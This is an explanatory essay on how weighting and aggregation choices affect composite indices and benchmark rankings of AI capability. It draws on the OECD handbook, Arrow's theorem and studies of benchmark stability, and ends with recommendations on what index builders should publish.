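*Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) uses Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, to show that the share of safe comparisons depends on how much the components agree. With two components and no ties, a comparison is safe exactly when both components put the pair in the same order, so the share of safe comparisons is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. If tau is 0.6, for example, 80% of comparisons are safe. Adding a component can lower that share but never raise it, because the leader might be behind on the new component.

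### Drawing weights at random

Dominance is a strict test of whether the verdict can change, but a builder may also want to know how often it does. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, is the standard guide to indices that rank countries. It describes how to test the influence of weights by simulation. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, divides these numbers by their sum to get weights, calculates the index and repeats this 10,000 times.

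For five job groups it is possible to work out the long-run results exactly:

| How the weights are drawn | P passes | Q passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of weights, all equally likely | 69% | 75% |
| The handbook's method | 76% | 83% |
| Mixtures of task count, wage bill and headcount, all equally likely | 78% | 100% |

The first two rows differ by seven or eight points, though both look like neutral ways of drawing weights. The handbook's method seldom produces very lopsided weights, which helps both systems. A result such as "P passes with 76% of weightings" therefore depends on the choice of sampling rule, much as the index depends on its weights, and isn't the probability that P is generally capable.

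The last row is more useful because it samples only weights that someone has argued for. It is also the only row that clearly separates P from Q. Sampling from all possible weights includes economies in which nearly everyone drives a truck, and these count against Q even though no such economy exists.

Simulation is more valuable when several choices vary at once. The handbook distinguishes *uncertainty analysis*, which measures how much the result varies, from *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much of that variation comes from each choice. P's index has six values if we combine the three weightings with two aggregation rules:

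| | Task count | Wage bill | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65% | 51% | 44.5% |
| Geometric mean | 52% | 38% | 32% |

P passes in three of the six cases. The weights account for 64% of the variance in these results and the rule for 36%, so people arguing about P should settle the weights first. If they weight by task count or headcount, both rules give P the same verdict, and the rule changes the verdict only if they weight by wage bill.

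In the handbook's example, an index of technology in 23 countries, the aggregation rule mattered a great deal even though all the weights were equal. South Korea ranked fifth with the arithmetic mean, ninth with a method based on pairwise comparisons and sixteenth with the geometric mean.

### The most favourable weights

Another approach is to give each system the weights that make it look best. The OECD handbook calls this the "benefit of the doubt". It was meant for countries, whose governments have different priorities and might object to being marked down for neglecting priorities they don't share.

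Scoring each AI system with the weights that favor it most is far too generous for ranking. With no limits on the weights, P gets 90% and Q gets 60%, because each is judged only on what it does best. In a related method, which compares each country with the best performers, every country that leads on a single indicator ties for first, so an AI system that was the best at formatting footnotes but very poor at everything else would also tie for first.

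The most favourable weights are better for refuting claims about what a system can do, and the least favourable are better for supporting them. Under the three listed weightings, P's best result is 65%, so the claim that P can do 70% of the work is wrong whichever we choose. Q's worst result is 50.5%, so its developer can claim "at least half" without choosing among the three.

When reasonable weights give a range of scores, a company advertising a system should probably quote the lowest. A laboratory that has promised to stop at some level of capability should look at the highest, because the danger is deciding too late that a model has reached that level.

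### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Some researchers have asked whether any way of combining tests can be satisfactory. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark uses only the order in which each test ranks the models. With at least three tests and three models, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

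- It produces a ranking whatever the tests' results are.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the order.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

In practice the last condition is usually the one that fails. An example in the OECD handbook, with models in place of countries, has seven tests:

| Number of tests | Order of the models, best to worst |
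|---|---|
| 3 | C, B, A, D |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 2 | A, D, C, B |

Each test gives 3 points to the model it ranks first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. A wins with 13 points, followed by B with 12, C with 11 and D with 6. If we remove D and each test gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, C has 8 points, B has 7 and A has 6. Removing D reverses the order of the other three, even though D came last and ranked below A on every test.

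The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use more information than rankings do. The difference between two models' averages depends only on their own scores, so a third model can't change their order unless the builder rescales the scores according to which models are included. Averaging is sound only if a point on one test is comparable with a point on another.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to a verdict on a single system, because it concerns rankings of three or more candidates, whereas a verdict compares one system with a fixed threshold. So the theorem doesn't prove that "generally capable" has no consistent meaning. It does give a reason to distrust leaderboards based on win rates, which count how often a model ranks above the others.

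### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt examined whether averages have a similar weakness in practice. They measured how much the ranking of models differs from test to test within a benchmark, a variation they call diversity. Then they looked for the changes to the tests that would alter the final ranking most.

The change they used was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays correct, a model's score becomes

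α × (old score) + (1 − α) × (score on random answers).

The last term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is the old score times α. Spoiling a test's answers therefore has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the test's weight, and the experiment is a search for the weights that disrupt the ranking most.

Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores and three artificial or rebuilt ones included for comparison. The worst weights reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a low-diversity set of eight similar language tests, and 54% on OpenLLM, a high-diversity benchmark that mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense.

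Zhang and Hardt call the changes "irrelevant" because they don't alter the order of the models on any one test. That seems wrong for the extreme cases, in which a test could lose up to 99% of its correct answers. This practically removes the test from the benchmark, and it would be strange if that made no difference. The high correlation is also partly unavoidable, since changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one test.

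A milder version of the experiment, which is harder to dismiss, required every test to keep at least half of its correct answers, so no test could count more than twice as much as another relative to the original weights. On OpenLLM, the worst such weights still reversed 13% of the pairs and moved one model by about 45 places in a list of 100. The models are from early 2024 or before, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their age.

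A builder could make a ranking that stays the same under any weights by using one test, or many copies of it. That would defeat the purpose of an index of general capability, which is meant to include kinds of work at which systems differ. A broad index will therefore be somewhat sensitive to its weights, and a very stable one gives readers reason to question how broad its tests are.

### When rankings agree after all

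Arrow's theorem requires a method that works for every possible set of results, but real results have patterns. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested how often those patterns make a consistent ranking possible. They used the results of 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Measures of accuracy, speed and answer length serve as the voters, and one model beats another if it ranks higher on most of them.

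Comparing models in pairs by how many measures each wins can produce a cycle, even with only three models. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. If shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two measures to one. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of models and measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

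With an odd number of measures, cycles can't occur if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Voters often rank parties this way from left to right. On the questions about human aging, the order is a newer GPT-4, an older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Accuracy ranks the model at one end highest, speed ranks the model at the other end highest, and length ranks the middle one highest. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three measures, although it is neither the most accurate nor the fastest.

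Of all the combinations tested, 93.65% gave a consistent ranking, compared with 66.64% for random data. But four of the six measures were slightly different ways of marking the same answers, so they nearly always agreed. The ranking was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, and consistent in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy measure, speed and length. The 80.84% figure is the better guide for anyone combining measures of different things. The sets of models were also small, and Gordienko and colleagues found that patterns favouring consistency become rarer as the number of models grows.

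Results outside MMLU were weaker. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning data sets, 40 of 80 gave a consistent ranking. In another 21, one model beat all the others, so a buyer could choose it without a full ranking. Where there is no such winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it, then choosing among them by whatever matters most for the application.

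That advice suits a buyer choosing among three candidates, but it is less useful for a claim about the share of work an AI can do, because counting each measure as one vote is itself a weighting. The OECD handbook allows unequal votes but warns against giving any one component more than half of the total, since that component would then decide the result by itself. Weighting by task count already gives software 40% of the total.

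### Which weights deserve a place on the list

If every possible weighting were admissible, hardly any verdict would survive. P's index could be anywhere from 10% to 90% and Q's from 40% to 60%, so neither verdict would survive at a 50% threshold, and the test would not distinguish P from Q. It would also fail any other system with one score above the threshold and another below it.

But the weights have to fit the claim. If the claim is about the work that employers pay for, the weights should come from the wage bill, and P has one result, 51.3%, instead of a range that starts at 44.5%. Much of P's range exists because "most work" is vague, and a more precise claim removes that part.

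Some of the range remains, because even a precise claim leaves choices about how to measure the weights. The wage bill depends on the year and on whether unpaid carers count. Including 25 of them at a carer's wage lowered P from 51.3% to 47.7%. A builder who has settled on the wage bill should still test the verdict under other versions of it, and P would fail that test too.

The opposite mistake is to keep the list too short. Someone who wanted P to look robust could list only task-count, equal and wage-bill weights, which give 65%, 56% and 51.3%, and announce that P passes with all of them. Readers would be unlikely to notice that headcount was missing if the other three sounded sensible. The simplest protection is to publish the list before testing the system. It would also help to let critics add weights afterward if they can say which question those weights answer.

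People who can't agree on weights may still agree on limits, such as the 5% and 15% used for GPT-5. Foster and colleagues show that checking only the corners of the permitted set, where the weights are as extreme as the limits allow, is enough to find the highest and lowest results. The GPT-5 limits give 252 corners, one for each way of choosing which five of the ten domains get 15%, and sorting the domain scores identifies the corners with the highest and lowest results.

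Seth (2021), in *Weights, Robustness & Composite Indicators*, advocates keeping equal weights and testing the rankings against a set of alternative weights. That seems right for AI too. Equal weights are easy to understand, but they become a problem when a reader takes them for the only possible ones.

### What to publish

An index's headline number should appear alongside the score for each component, the weights and the reason for them, the results with the alternative weights, and the point at which changing the weights reverses the verdict.

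The component scores matter most because anyone can use them to recalculate the total with different weights. Hendrycks and colleagues published all ten of GPT-5's scores, so a reader can find in a minute that its total could be 43.5%.

Mouchel and colleagues show what reporting the alternatives can look like. They published the results of their exposure index for five levels of credit for tasks that need new software, next to those from the 2023 ratings. These are the numbers of American workers in occupations that count as more than half exposed:

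| Credit for tasks that need new software | 2023 ratings | Index adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| A quarter | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The order of the two columns flips at a credit somewhere between a quarter and a half. Another of their conclusions is that the new index is a closer match than the 2023 ratings to the occupations where people use Claude, and this holds at all five levels of credit. The closer match is partly because its builders fitted the index to Claude usage data. A version without that fitting also matched better at every level, which is stronger evidence.

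Published weights don't necessarily show how much each component influences the result. *Ratings and Rankings* compared the importance that index developers wanted each component to have, by their own account, with its actual influence. In most cases, correlations between the components meant that no set of nonnegative weights summing to one could achieve the stated importance. If an index developer says that nursing and programming matter equally, readers should want to see how far the ranking moves when each is left out in turn.

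The flip point is the shortest of the four to state, and probably the most useful to someone who reads only one line. For P, a report could write "51.3% by wage bill; below 50% if headcount makes up more than 19% of the weighting."
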